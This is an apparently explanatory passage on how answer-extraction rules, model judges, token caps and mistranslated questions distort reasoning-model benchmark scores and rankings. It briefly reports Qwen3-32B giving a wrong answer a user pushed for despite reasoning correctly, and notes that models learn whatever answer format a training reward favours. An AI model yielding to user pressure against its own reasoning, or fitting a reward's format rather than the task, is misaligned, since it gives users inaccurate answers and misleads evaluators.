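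The accuracy gain in the team's own paper seems to depend on the scorer. In March 2026, Sang, Xu and colleagues reported in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* that the method cut response length on MATH-500 by 57% to 59% while raising accuracy by 9 to 16 points. They argued that accuracy rose because much of what reasoning models write is "actively harmful". The abstract of a later version, *CRISP*, repeats the figures. Neither abstract names a scorer, but of the four scorers in the post, only B gives gains of about that size (7.6 and 12.8 points), and C gives none.

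The *CRISP* model card on Hugging Face gives results from a scorer that accepts either format. On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 95.7% both before and after training with the simpler of two conciseness instructions, while the 14B model rose from 93.0% to 96.3%. The method still shortened responses by about 56%, as designed, but these scores make the claim that shorter reasoning is much more accurate look far weaker.

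The same problem affects studies of other training methods. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most used baselines well below those published elsewhere. One paper reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from a baseline of 49%. Several other evaluations put the model at about 64% before this training. If the score after training is right, the gain over the higher baseline is about 6 points.

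A reader of *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the version of the audit posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a better harness might have raised both scores by 15 points and left the gain intact. The auditors agreed that someone should ideally re-mark every model in one setup, but said the papers' trained models had not been released. The audit therefore casts doubt on the gains but does not disprove them. Controlled experiments are stronger evidence. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) tested models trained on worked examples and found that most of their improvement came from matching the format.

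Training can also make a model's output format worse. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose one of five actions, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 6%. A parser could not read 35 of its 50 outputs. They also reported 20% accuracy on the 15 readable outputs. That is no better than chance, so bad formatting alone does not explain the low accuracy.

The scorer used during training also matters, because a model learns whatever format earns the reward. *ReSPO* (2026) reports that its training reward required a strict match with the boxed answer, but it scored its main results with Math-Verify. If the evaluation had also used the strict match, some of the gain might have come only from the model learning to box its answers.

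### One family, one prompt and a cap on length

The scorer experiment covers two models from one family, with one prompt, and the team that reported it also built the training method. The team reports no hand-checked sample of the answers, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated the comparison. The size of the gap should not carry over to other models, because it depends on how often a model ignores the "Answer:" instruction. With thinking traces off and an extra reminder about the "Answer:" line, scorer A missed correct boxed answers in only 9.5% of the 8B model's outputs.

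Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the training method in *Better Starts, Better Ends*, and Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 rose from 86.2% to 89.6%. They capped responses at 8,192 tokens, whereas the scorer experiment allowed 30,000. Their starting score is about ten points below scorer C's, probably in large part because the cap cut off long traces before the model reached an answer. A model that writes less finishes within the cap more often, so it can score higher without reasoning any better.

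Kaur and colleagues found this pattern in a related method, in which the teacher sees a worked solution instead of an instruction to be concise. With caps of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the original models or better. With caps of 32,000 or more, they did no better and often worse.

The token cap may also explain why two teams got opposite results for CRISP on AIME 2025. Dong and colleagues measured a rise from 26.25% to 39.58% for the 8B model with an 8,192-token cap, while the other team's model card shows a fall from 70.4% to 58.8% with a 30,000-token budget. The cap may not account for the whole difference, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the two teams trained separate copies of the model.

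## Five ways of finding the answer reorder a model family

In October 2025 Jo and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER showed that, in multiple-choice tests, the method used to find the answer letter in a model's response can by itself change which model in a family ranks first. Finding the letter is all the scorer has to do, without the computer algebra or rounding rules that maths problems can require.

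One study tested five open reasoning models on MMLU and applied five answer-extraction rules to the same outputs. Three were Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, where the number gives the size in billions of parameters. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, are small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 models.

### The five rules on one output

Suppose the earlier question about getting exactly one head in two coin tosses has the options (A) 1/4, (B) 1/2, (C) 1/3 and (D) 3/4. As before, the model first goes wrong in its trace, writing "so 1/3, which is (C)", and then settles on 1/2. Its final answer has two lines, "The answer is 1/2." and "A list of the four outcomes confirms it."

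| Rule | What it searches for | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | The text after "The answer is" or a similar phrase | 1/2 |
| Flexible extraction | A letter in round brackets | C |
| Instructed format | The word "answer", a colon and a letter, as in `"answer": "B"` | nothing |
| Answer-is-correct | A letter in bold in a set phrase, as in `answer is **B**` or `**B** is correct` | nothing |
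| Last letter | The last A, B, C or D that stands alone | A |

All five rules mark the correct answer wrong. Strict match returns the option's text instead of its letter. Flexible extraction returns an option the model abandoned halfway through the trace, and the last-letter rule returns the word "A" from the start of the closing sentence. If the final answer had been `"answer": "B"`, the format Qwen recommends requesting in multiple-choice benchmarks, the instructed-format and last-letter rules would have returned B, but flexible extraction would still have returned C.

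According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), a trace states an answer about eight times on average, and in about 87% of cases all of these statements agree. A rule that extracts any one of them will therefore usually get the model's real choice. The risk of error is higher when a rule extracts a letter that the model mentions while working through the options.

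Questions that ask for the incorrect option make this worse. If the model checks four statements one at a time to find the false one, it may write `**A** is correct` about the first. The answer-is-correct rule can then return A, even though the model has just ruled it out as the answer.

One remedy is to delete the trace before searching for the answer. In August 2025, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) announced an option in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* that does this. In the coin example, flexible extraction would then find nothing instead of returning C.

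Letter rules can also give credit by accident. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines an extractor that returns the whole response when it finds no box. The scorer compares only the first character with the correct letter, so a response that opens with the word "Answer" counts as option A. Across 33,000 outputs, this error gave credit to 6.99% of outputs from models before reinforcement learning and 4.61% afterwards, so the gain from training looked smaller than it was.

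### How the order changes

When each model was scored under its best rule, Qwen3-14B reached 83.8% on MMLU. The 8B and 32B models both reached 82.1%, so the largest model did no better than one a quarter of its size.

The results varied more on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options per question. The last row gives the team's own method, Answer Regeneration, which the next part explains.

| Rule, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
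|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 15.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Flexible extraction | 47.1% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Instructed format | 45.8% | 59.5% | 52.6% |
| Answer-is-correct | 64.2% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Last letter | 62.0% | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| The harness's own rule for this test | 64.6% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Answer Regeneration | 72.0% | 72.6% | 77.0% |

Each of the three models ranks first under at least one rule. The 8B model's lead under strict match means little, since that rule rejects most correct answers from all three. The instructed-format result is harder to dismiss because the 14B model leads the 32B model by seven points, with scores above 50%.

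On GSM8K the answers are numbers, and the team adapted the rules accordingly.

| Rule, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Flexible extraction | 19.3% | 33.5% | 33.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Instructed format | 88.6% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 54.8% | 85.8% |
| Answer-is-correct | 91.9% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
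| Answer Regeneration | 91.1% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 91.1% |

Qwen3-32B scores 3.3% under strict match on a test where it solves about 95% of the problems. R1-Qwen3-8B scores nearly 52 points higher than Qwen3-32B under flexible extraction, but almost 8 points lower under the instructed format.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar effect when scoring one fixed set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K. Three rules gave scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The 87.87% came from a rule that Verma also calls strict, but which looks for a number after four hash signs. NAVER's strict match gave the same model 1.7% on the same benchmark, so readers learn very little from a paper that reports only "strict match".

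### Asking the model again

Answer Regeneration replaces the search with a second run of the model. The harness sends back the question and everything the model wrote, followed by the prompt "Answer:", and the scorer takes the answer from the model's short continuation. In the coin example, the input would contain both the model's conclusion, 1/2, and the list of options, so the model would probably write B.

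| Model, MMLU | Best extraction rule | Answer Regeneration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

The three Qwen3 models now rank in order of size. The method also did better than every rule for all five models on MMLU-Pro and for all but one on GSM8K. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.8 points higher on GSM8K with the answer-is-correct rule.

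Higher scores could come from a more lenient scorer, so the team had people check maths outputs on which regeneration and conventional extraction disagreed. The regenerated answer was correct in 16.3% of these cases and the extracted answer in 6.1%. In the remaining 77.6%, presumably, the model got the problem wrong and neither answer was correct. The results clearly favour regeneration, though this check would not reveal errors that both methods share.

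The team also compared its MMLU-Pro results with those of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, which reports 79.8% for Qwen3-32B. The team got 77.0% with regeneration, but only 63.0% when it applied Artificial Analysis's extraction rules to NAVER's outputs, perhaps because those rules suit the prompts that Artificial Analysis uses.

### Should the larger model win?

Jo and colleagues also argue that their method can be trusted because its ranking of the Qwen3 models matches the usual expectation that larger models do better. This assumes that larger models do better, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

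Bad scorers can pass this test. On GSM8K, strict match ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size even though it rejected nearly all their correct answers. In the earlier comparison on MATH-500, the only scorer that ranked Qwen3-14B above Qwen3-8B was the one that missed most of the correct answers.

Larger models do not always do better in other research either. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares 31 models and has a separate category for problems on which small models beat large ones by more than five points. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports that larger models can have more trouble than smaller ones recovering when researchers insert a short irrelevant thought into the trace.

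The NAVER study contains better evidence that the larger models score higher. The team also ran MMLU without reasoning and scored it by option probabilities, which requires no answer extraction. The 8B, 14B and 32B models scored 72.2%, 75.7% and 78.4%. These scores measure what the models know before they reason, and reasoning could change the order.

### Reading the trace or solving the question again

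A second run might also let the model fix its mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that models, especially larger ones, can give the right final answer after researchers corrupt the trace, even when the question is removed from the prompt. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, similarly found that when a final answer overturned the conclusion of the trace, the model had typically started the task again after the trace ended.

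If larger models are better at this kind of repair, regeneration could help the 32B model more than the others and so put the Qwen3 models in order of size. On MMLU, the 32B model gained about four times as much as the others.

The NAVER team mostly ruled this out by giving each model's traces to other models and having them write the final answer. Qwen3-0.6B scored 86.3% when it answered from Qwen3-32B's traces, against 87.1% for Qwen3-32B itself. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-0.6B reaches only 55.6% by its own reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. It could not have repaired many of the larger model's mistakes, so nearly all of the 32B model's gain must have come from answers already in its traces.

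*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) supports this for two other Qwen3 models, the 4B and the 14B. On questions about supplied documents, they scored within 2 points of their usual results when given only the last line of the trace. Removing that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

The choice of regenerator still matters somewhat. R1-Llama-8B's traces scored between 67.5% and 72.5% depending on which of the eight regenerators wrote the final answers, and 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B wrote them itself. When R1-Qwen3-8B wrote the final answers for the three Qwen3 models, their scores fell by two to four points, and the 14B model ended up 0.1 points below the 8B. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps because they consider giving the final answer part of what the benchmark tests.

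Many evaluators use a separate model to extract answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), for example, first runs a list of search patterns, then uses the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini to extract the answer letter from the response. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained for this job, both called xFinder. On ordinary outputs, these agreed with human annotators more often than search patterns did. The team then tested them on responses with no clear answer, for which the correct output was "[No valid answer]".

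On MMLU-Redux the larger xFinder named a letter anyway for 15% to 59% of these responses, depending on how the team had worded them. Between 68% and 75% of those letters were correct, compared with 25% for guessing, so the extractor was answering the question itself. The smaller xFinder named a letter for up to 97% of the responses but was right only about as often as chance. The choice of extractor can therefore raise a weak model's score if the extractor is strong, or add noise if it is weak.

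Even a model that reads its own trace may not return the answer it gave the user. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen3-32B reasoned its way to the right option but then wrote a wrong one that the user had pushed for. In 83.8% of these cases, the correct letter had the highest probability at the point between the trace and the answer. A scorer that reads the answer there would mark those wrong replies as correct.

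### The test against model judges

TriviaQA is a set of open-ended trivia questions. Each question comes with a long list of accepted answers, so string matching works better here than on most open-ended questions. Jo and colleagues used it to compare their method with six model judges. Five were reasoning models given a standard grading prompt, and the sixth was xVerify, which Chen and colleagues trained specifically to mark answers.

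| Scorer, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-is-correct rule | 44.2% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Answer Regeneration | 47.0% | 53.7% | 55.3% | 24.1% | 55.8% |
| Judge: Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 18.2% | 41.3% |
| Judge: Qwen3-14B | 49.2% | 56.4% | 49.5% | 19.4% | 41.1% |
| Judge: Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
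| Judge: R1-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
| Judge: R1-Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 54.8% | 47.6% | 17.7% | 39.6% |
| Judge: xVerify | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.7% | 0.0% |

Three judges failed badly. Qwen3-32B rejected almost everything, R1-Llama-8B accepted almost everything, and xVerify accepted answers only from R1-Llama-8B, the weakest model under most of the other scorers.

People marked samples of 100 answers to confirm this. The Qwen3-32B judge accepted 8 of the 51 correct answers in its sample, and the R1-Llama-8B judge accepted 64 of 70 wrong ones. String matching on regenerated answers accepted 65 of 75 correct answers and no wrong ones. The team concluded that string matching after regeneration is more reliable than a model judge.

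The evidence for that is limited. The human check covered the three judges that failed but none of the three that gave plausible scores. The three plausible judges agree to within two points on every model, and all of them put Qwen3-14B about seven points ahead of Qwen3-32B, whereas regeneration puts the 32B model ahead by 1.6 points. Nobody has marked the answers that would show which ranking is right.

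It is also odd that Qwen3-32B accepted about 3% of the answers as a judge while the smaller models in its family accepted about half. A fault in the grading prompt, or in the program that reads the judge's verdict, seems more likely than a real difference in judgement. Judges do make mistakes, but these three failures are weak evidence about how a working judge would perform.

### Traces that never reach an answer

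Jo and colleagues limited each output to 4,096 tokens. Qwen recommends 32,768 for most questions, eight times as many, so the limit probably cut off some traces before the model had answered.

Extraction rules do badly on thinking traces. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, a rule-based extractor found an explicit answer in only 34.0% of them, so when the final answer is missing, there is often nothing to extract. Verma reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-8B ran with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens. None of its responses got beyond the trace, and it scored 8.4% on GSM8K.

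Regeneration returns an answer even when the cap cuts off a trace before the model answers, which the NAVER team counts as an advantage. Part of its gain may therefore come from questions the model never answered. If the cap cuts off a tenth of the traces on a four-option test, a rule that returns nothing gets no marks for them, while blind guessing would add 2.5 points to the score on average. A model with a partial trace to work from should do better than blind guessing.

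In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after every step and forced the model to answer from the partial trace. Their main tests used models that reason about images. One of these, MM-Eureka, scored 75.8% on the multiple-choice test VMCBench without reasoning and 76.4% after a full trace. On MathVerse, a maths test with diagrams, the scores were 38.6% and 48.2%. Forcing an answer therefore lowers scores much more on some tests than on others.

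A forced answer can also be better than the one the model would have reached. Caldarella and colleagues found that models had a correct answer at some point in the trace but ended with a wrong one on about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open ones. A cap that happened to stop the trace between those two answers would make the final answer correct.

This makes it hard to say how much of NAVER's gain came from extracting finished answers more accurately and how much from forcing answers from unfinished outputs. The gaps between the extraction rules might also be smaller with a cap of 32,768 tokens, because more outputs would contain a final answer.

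*Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which tests whether models stick to environmentally sound decisions, avoids the problem by letting the models finish reasoning and then making a separate call that returns the choice in a fixed format, with one follow-up question if that fails. The researchers adopted this method after tight caps had left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. With it, at least 96% of the responses from every affected model were usable. The researchers also recorded whether each answer came from the first call, from the follow-up or not at all, so readers can check how many answers the model gave only when asked again.

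## Number formats and translation errors in a multilingual maths test

The scorers for MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU only had to handle English text. In a multilingual test, two thousand can appear as 2,000, 2.000, 2 000 or ২০০০, and a scorer that accepts only the English form marks the others wrong. Google researchers found this fault and mistranslated questions in one of the most widely used multilingual maths tests. After they fixed both, most of the gap in scores between English and the other languages disappeared.

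The 2022 paper *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* introduced Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), a test made by translating 250 GSM8K problems by hand into ten languages. Because each language has the same problems, a lower score in French than in English looks like a weakness of the model. The developers of Qwen3, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 have all published MGSM results. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran a public MGSM leaderboard using OpenAI's published grading scripts.

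### The first results

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) first produced results that a research team might have published in good faith. They ran 11 models once on every question, using a prompt and answer-extraction code from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and benchmarks. The prompt is in the language of the question and asks for the reasoning, then a last line with the answer after a keyword, such as "Answer:" in English or "Réponse:" in French.

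| Model | English | French | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 80.0% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 85.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 74.0% |

GPT-5 lost 17.6 points in French but only 2.4 in Swahili, which has far less training text. Eight of the 11 models did worse in French than in Swahili. Nearly every model did badly in French and well in Russian, which suggested that something was wrong with the test. Taken at face value, the French scores could have led researchers to conclude that mathematical skill carries over badly to French, and developers to train on more French maths.

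### How the code reads a number

Kaggle's function keeps the text after the last occurrence of the keyword and deletes the commas. It then finds the last match for the pattern `\d+\.?\d*`, which means some digits, perhaps a dot, and perhaps more digits. If the match contains a dot, the function strips any zeros from the end, and then the dot if nothing follows it.

| Step | 2,000 | 2.000 | 2 000 | ২০০০ |
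|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete commas | 2000 | 2.000 | 2 000 | ২০০০ |
| Find numbers | 2000 | 2.000 | 2 and 000 | ২০০০ |
| Keep the last one | 2000 | 2.000 | 000 | ২০০০ |
| Strip zeros after a dot | 2000 | 2 | 000 | ২০০০ |
| Compare with 2000 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |

In English, 2.000 means 2, so stripping the zeros is harmless, but in French, stripping them changes two thousand into two. Using a space as the thousands separator can also make a wrong answer count as correct. If the reference answer is 500 and a French response ends with 1 500, the function returns 500.

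Peter and colleagues describe 2.000 as the French format, but *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists a thin space as the thousands separator in France, so the models may well have used both. A scorer that removes only ordinary spaces will still split a number at a thin space, which is a different character from the one the space bar types.

In Python, `\d` matches decimal digits in any script, so the extraction function finds the Bengali ২০০০ and returns it unchanged. The scorer then marks the answer wrong because it compares text, and ২০০০ and 2000 are different characters. Converting both to integers first would have fixed this, since Python parses ২০০০ as 2000. Converting to numbers would not have helped with the French 2.000, which Python parses as 2.

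The team's replacement function ignores the keyword and takes the last run of digits, dots, commas and spaces in the response. It removes the spaces, drops a final .00 or ,00, which is probably the cents in a price, and deletes the remaining dots and commas. All three versions in Western digits then become 2000. For Bengali, the team added a table that converts each digit to its Western equivalent. This conversion has to come before the search because the new function uses a different search library, RE2, in which `\d` matches only 0 to 9. Otherwise, answers in Bengali digits would fail at extraction instead of at comparison.

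The new function works because every MGSM answer is a whole number. On a test with decimals, it would turn 2.5 into 25, and the team warns against reusing it unchanged on other tasks.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, reports a similar fault. Its scorer read 114.200, the Greek way of writing 114,200, as 114.2. One model wrote six answers with a Greek thousands dot, and the scorer rejected five of them although they were correct. It also read 3,5 (three and a half) as 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. The five rejections were among 1,100 answers, too few to affect the paper's conclusions. But every accuracy figure in the paper came from this scorer, and the team noticed the fault only while checking whether the same code could provide the reward in reinforcement learning. As a reward, it would have penalised the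 model for writing numbers the Greek way.

One solution is to give each language its own rules for reading numbers. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* when they search a model's working for intermediate results. Their code treats dots as thousands separators in French, German, Danish and six other languages, and converts Arabic digits and the Devanagari digits of Hindi and Marathi. It applies the English convention to all other languages, including Russian, Ukrainian and Estonian, which normally write decimals with a comma, so it can still misread some numbers.

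### Questions that changed in translation

The other fault was in the questions, some of which changed meaning in translation even though professional translators had worked on MGSM. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that price. The German version applies the discount to every glass after the first. Ten glasses therefore cost $40 in English and $32 in German, and the scorer marks a model wrong for solving the German problem correctly.

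In another German question, "Tuesday" became "Thursday", which made the problem unsolvable as written. Most models inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly, so the mistake didn't show up in the scores, and the team found it only by reading the questions.

To find errors on a larger scale, the team looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong in a given language. Gemini 2.5 Pro then retranslated these questions and checked that the new versions kept all the facts. If models still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original. They changed 22 of the 250 English questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous. One was wrong because the expected answer was a combined salary of $95,200, but the wording led to about $99,077.

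### What each repair contributed

The team scored every model on the old and the corrected questions, using both the old and the new extraction for each, which gives four scores per model and language. These are the results for French.

| Model, French | Neither repair | New extraction only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.8% | 90.0% | 94.8% | 98.0% |
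| DeepSeek R1 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Average of all 11 models | 84.7% | 89.7% | 93.0% | 97.9% |

GPT-5 gained 10 points from the new extraction and 8 from the corrected questions. R1 gained nothing from the new extraction, so the old code must have been able to read its number format. On average, correcting the questions added 8.3 points and the new extraction added 5.0, so translation errors lowered the French scores more than number formats did.

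Peter and colleagues expected number formats to cause problems in German too, because German uses the same separators. But the new extraction did not change any of the 11 models' German scores. A different number format lowers scores only if models use it in their answers. The whole improvement in German, from 93.6% to 99.6% for GPT-5, came from the corrected questions.

In Bengali, the new extraction mattered more, and the two repairs interacted.

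| Model, Bengali | Neither repair | New extraction only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0% | 80.8% | 70.4% | 85.6% |
| Average of all 11 models | 84.3% | 89.9% | 86.1% | 95.5% |

Peter and colleagues credit the digit conversion for Gemma 3 27B's rise from 45.2% to 91.2%, but the higher score also reflects the corrected questions. The new extraction alone raised the score to 86.4%.

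With the old extraction code, both Gemma models scored lower on the corrected questions than on the originals. The old code also rejected more correct answers from other models on the corrected questions. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.2 points on the original questions and 7.2 on the corrected ones, and DeepSeek V3's by 0.4 and 6.4. This may be because Gemini wrote some numbers in Bengali digits when it retranslated the questions, and the models then copied that style in their answers. According to Reddy and colleagues, the original MGSM kept Western digits in every language. A team that had repaired only the translations might have concluded that the new questions were harder for Gemma.

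### Rankings before and after

In Bengali, Gemma 3 12B first led the 27B model by 28.8 points. Changing only the answer extraction put the 27B model ahead by 5.6 points. Both scores used the same model answers, so the reversal came entirely from the scorer. If the new verdicts are right, the 27B model answered 216 of the 250 questions correctly, and the old scorer rejected 103 of those answers, or 48%. The 12B model answered 202 correctly, and the old scorer rejected 17 of them, or 8%. The 27B model wrote in Bengali digits much more often than the 12B model.

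In French, GPT-5 originally ranked tenth out of 11 models, behind the smaller GPT-5 Nano and 6.8 points behind Gemma 3 27B. Correcting only the questions left the gap to Gemma at 6.8 points, while using only the new extraction made the two models tie at 90.0%. With both repairs, GPT-5 led by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, which is too small a lead to show which model is better. The results do show that Gemma's original lead came from flaws in the test, and that nine of the 11 models are now too close together in French for the test to rank them.

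The repairs also closed most of the gaps between languages for the strongest models. GPT-5 now scores 1.2 points higher in English than in French, a difference of three questions. The difference between its best and worst languages is 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these three models scores highest in English.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

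The evidence is strongest for the new extraction, because it changed only the marking of existing answers. The corrected questions are harder to judge, because the team looked for errors where strong models failed and kept revising until the models succeeded, which was bound to bring those models' scores closer to 100%. Some of the original failures may have come from a model's poor grasp of Swahili or Telugu instead of a bad translation, and this procedure could have reworded such questions until the model understood them. The team's published examples are real errors, but a native speaker who hadn't seen the models' answers would have been a better judge of the rest.

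Using Gemini to correct the questions could also favour Gemini, but Peter and colleagues think the effect is negligible because all the strong models solve nearly every question. Gemini had no visible advantage in French, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.8% on the corrected questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100%.

The Greek study shows that the choice of translator can matter, though. The team translated GSM8K questions into Greek with the same commercial model that had written the maths traces in the training data. The original model scored 95.6% on 250 questions translated by people, but 90.7% on the machine-translated ones. Every model trained on the traces scored slightly higher on the machine translations than on the human ones. With the machine translations included, the trained model seemed to beat the original by 0.6 points, but on the human translations alone the original led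 by 1.1 points. The questions were new to both models, and the team concluded that the trained models had adapted to the translator's style.

Contamination may also have widened the gap between languages. MGSM has been public since 2022 and its English questions for longer, so models may have seen the questions and answers in training. If they saw the English versions more often, the English scores would have risen most. The team argues that the repairs closed much of the gap without removing any contamination, so the faults in the test must have been a major cause.

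Strong models score so close to 100% on the corrected MGSM that it can't show whether they would fall behind in French or Telugu on harder maths. Weaker models still score lower in some other languages than in English. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili after both repairs. Gemma 3 12B scores 97.2% in English but averages 90.4% across the other ten languages.

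### Newer tests still find gaps

Researchers have since built more varied tests. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in problems across nine languages, so that a memorised answer no longer helps. Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, from Enevoldsen and colleagues, does the same in 15 languages, with 20 versions of each of its 100 problem templates. The translators all used language models to write first drafts, which native speakers then reviewed. To find remaining errors, the team examined every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong, and native speakers corrected the faulty translations.

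Even with this checking, all the strong models did better in English. The team ran the reasoning models with their thinking traces on, and ran the Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning.

| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.0% | 94.7% | 90.2% (Marathi) |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 89.4% | 84.0% (Icelandic) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.5% | 90.7% | 86.7% (Marathi) |
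| Gemma 3 12B | 95.4% | 87.5% | 77.8% (Marathi) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% (Marathi) |

The two Gemma models allow a rough comparison between MGSM and Multilingual GSM-Symbolic. The 27B model's average gap between English and the other languages is 5.1 points on the corrected MGSM, down from 14.0 before the repairs, and 5.8 on Multilingual GSM-Symbolic. For the 12B model, the gaps are 6.8 and 7.9. The two tests cover different languages, so the close match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the corrected MGSM gives about the right gap for these models and that they really are weaker outside English.

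Format still accounts for some of the gap in the newer test. The prompt asks for the answer in a box, and the team marks a response without a readable answer as wrong because it considers following the instruction part of the task. Models used the box in 94.5% of German responses but only 77.1% of Marathi ones. Formatting can't explain the whole gap, since models also copied fewer of the question's numbers into their working in languages with less web text. The language a model reasons in can also affect its score.

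Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, may have had a formatting problem in English. It scored 22.7% in English and averaged 58.5% in the other languages, while its size and the features of English would predict an English score of about 75%. Enevoldsen and colleagues treat the low score as a quirk of how the model handles English. But a 70-billion-parameter model that can do school maths in 14 other languages can probably do it in English too, so its English responses would be worth checking for formatting problems.

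A strict scorer can also hide a gap between languages. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) compares English and Bengali on questions with fixed answer options, using an exact-match scorer that requires the response to begin with the option label. Mistral 7B, a small open model, often failed to do this in English, so it averaged only 17.0%. A model judge put its accuracy at 62.7% in English and 32.8% in Bengali. Exact match hid this drop of almost half because it scored the English responses so low.

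### When the digits are part of the task

Marking ২০০০ (2000) wrong in MGSM is hard to defend. The Bengali prompt asks for the final answer as a single number and does not specify which digits to use. A model that replies in Bengali digits has followed the instructions, and the question is about arithmetic, so the scorer should accept either script.

In *KhatianDoc*, Hasan, Ratul and colleagues (2026) tested six image-reading models on 107 handwritten land records from Bangladesh. In one task, the models had to copy fields such as plot numbers, and the scorer required the text to match exactly. The prompt and the reference answers used Bengali digits, but GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits on 97 of the 107 documents. The scorer therefore marked those plot numbers wrong even when the model had read them correctly.

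The script of a plot number seems to be a matter of format, because ১২৩ and 123 identify the same plot. A land office might still need Bengali digits in its register, but a benchmark could score that separately. Hasan and colleagues point out the problem but don't report a score with the digits converted, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o Mini's failure came from the digits. It scored 0.10% on the table rows, while the other five models scored between 5% and 26%.

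The same records contain numbers whose script is part of the task. Bangladeshi law records shares of land in units called Ana, Ganda, Kora, Kranti and Til, some of which have their own written symbols. A whole plot is 16 Ana, an Ana is 20 Ganda and a Ganda is 4 Kora. A share of 3 Ana, 5 Ganda and 2 Kora is therefore

$$\frac{3}{16} + \frac{5}{16 \times 20} + \frac{2}{16 \times 20 \times 4} = 0.2046875$$

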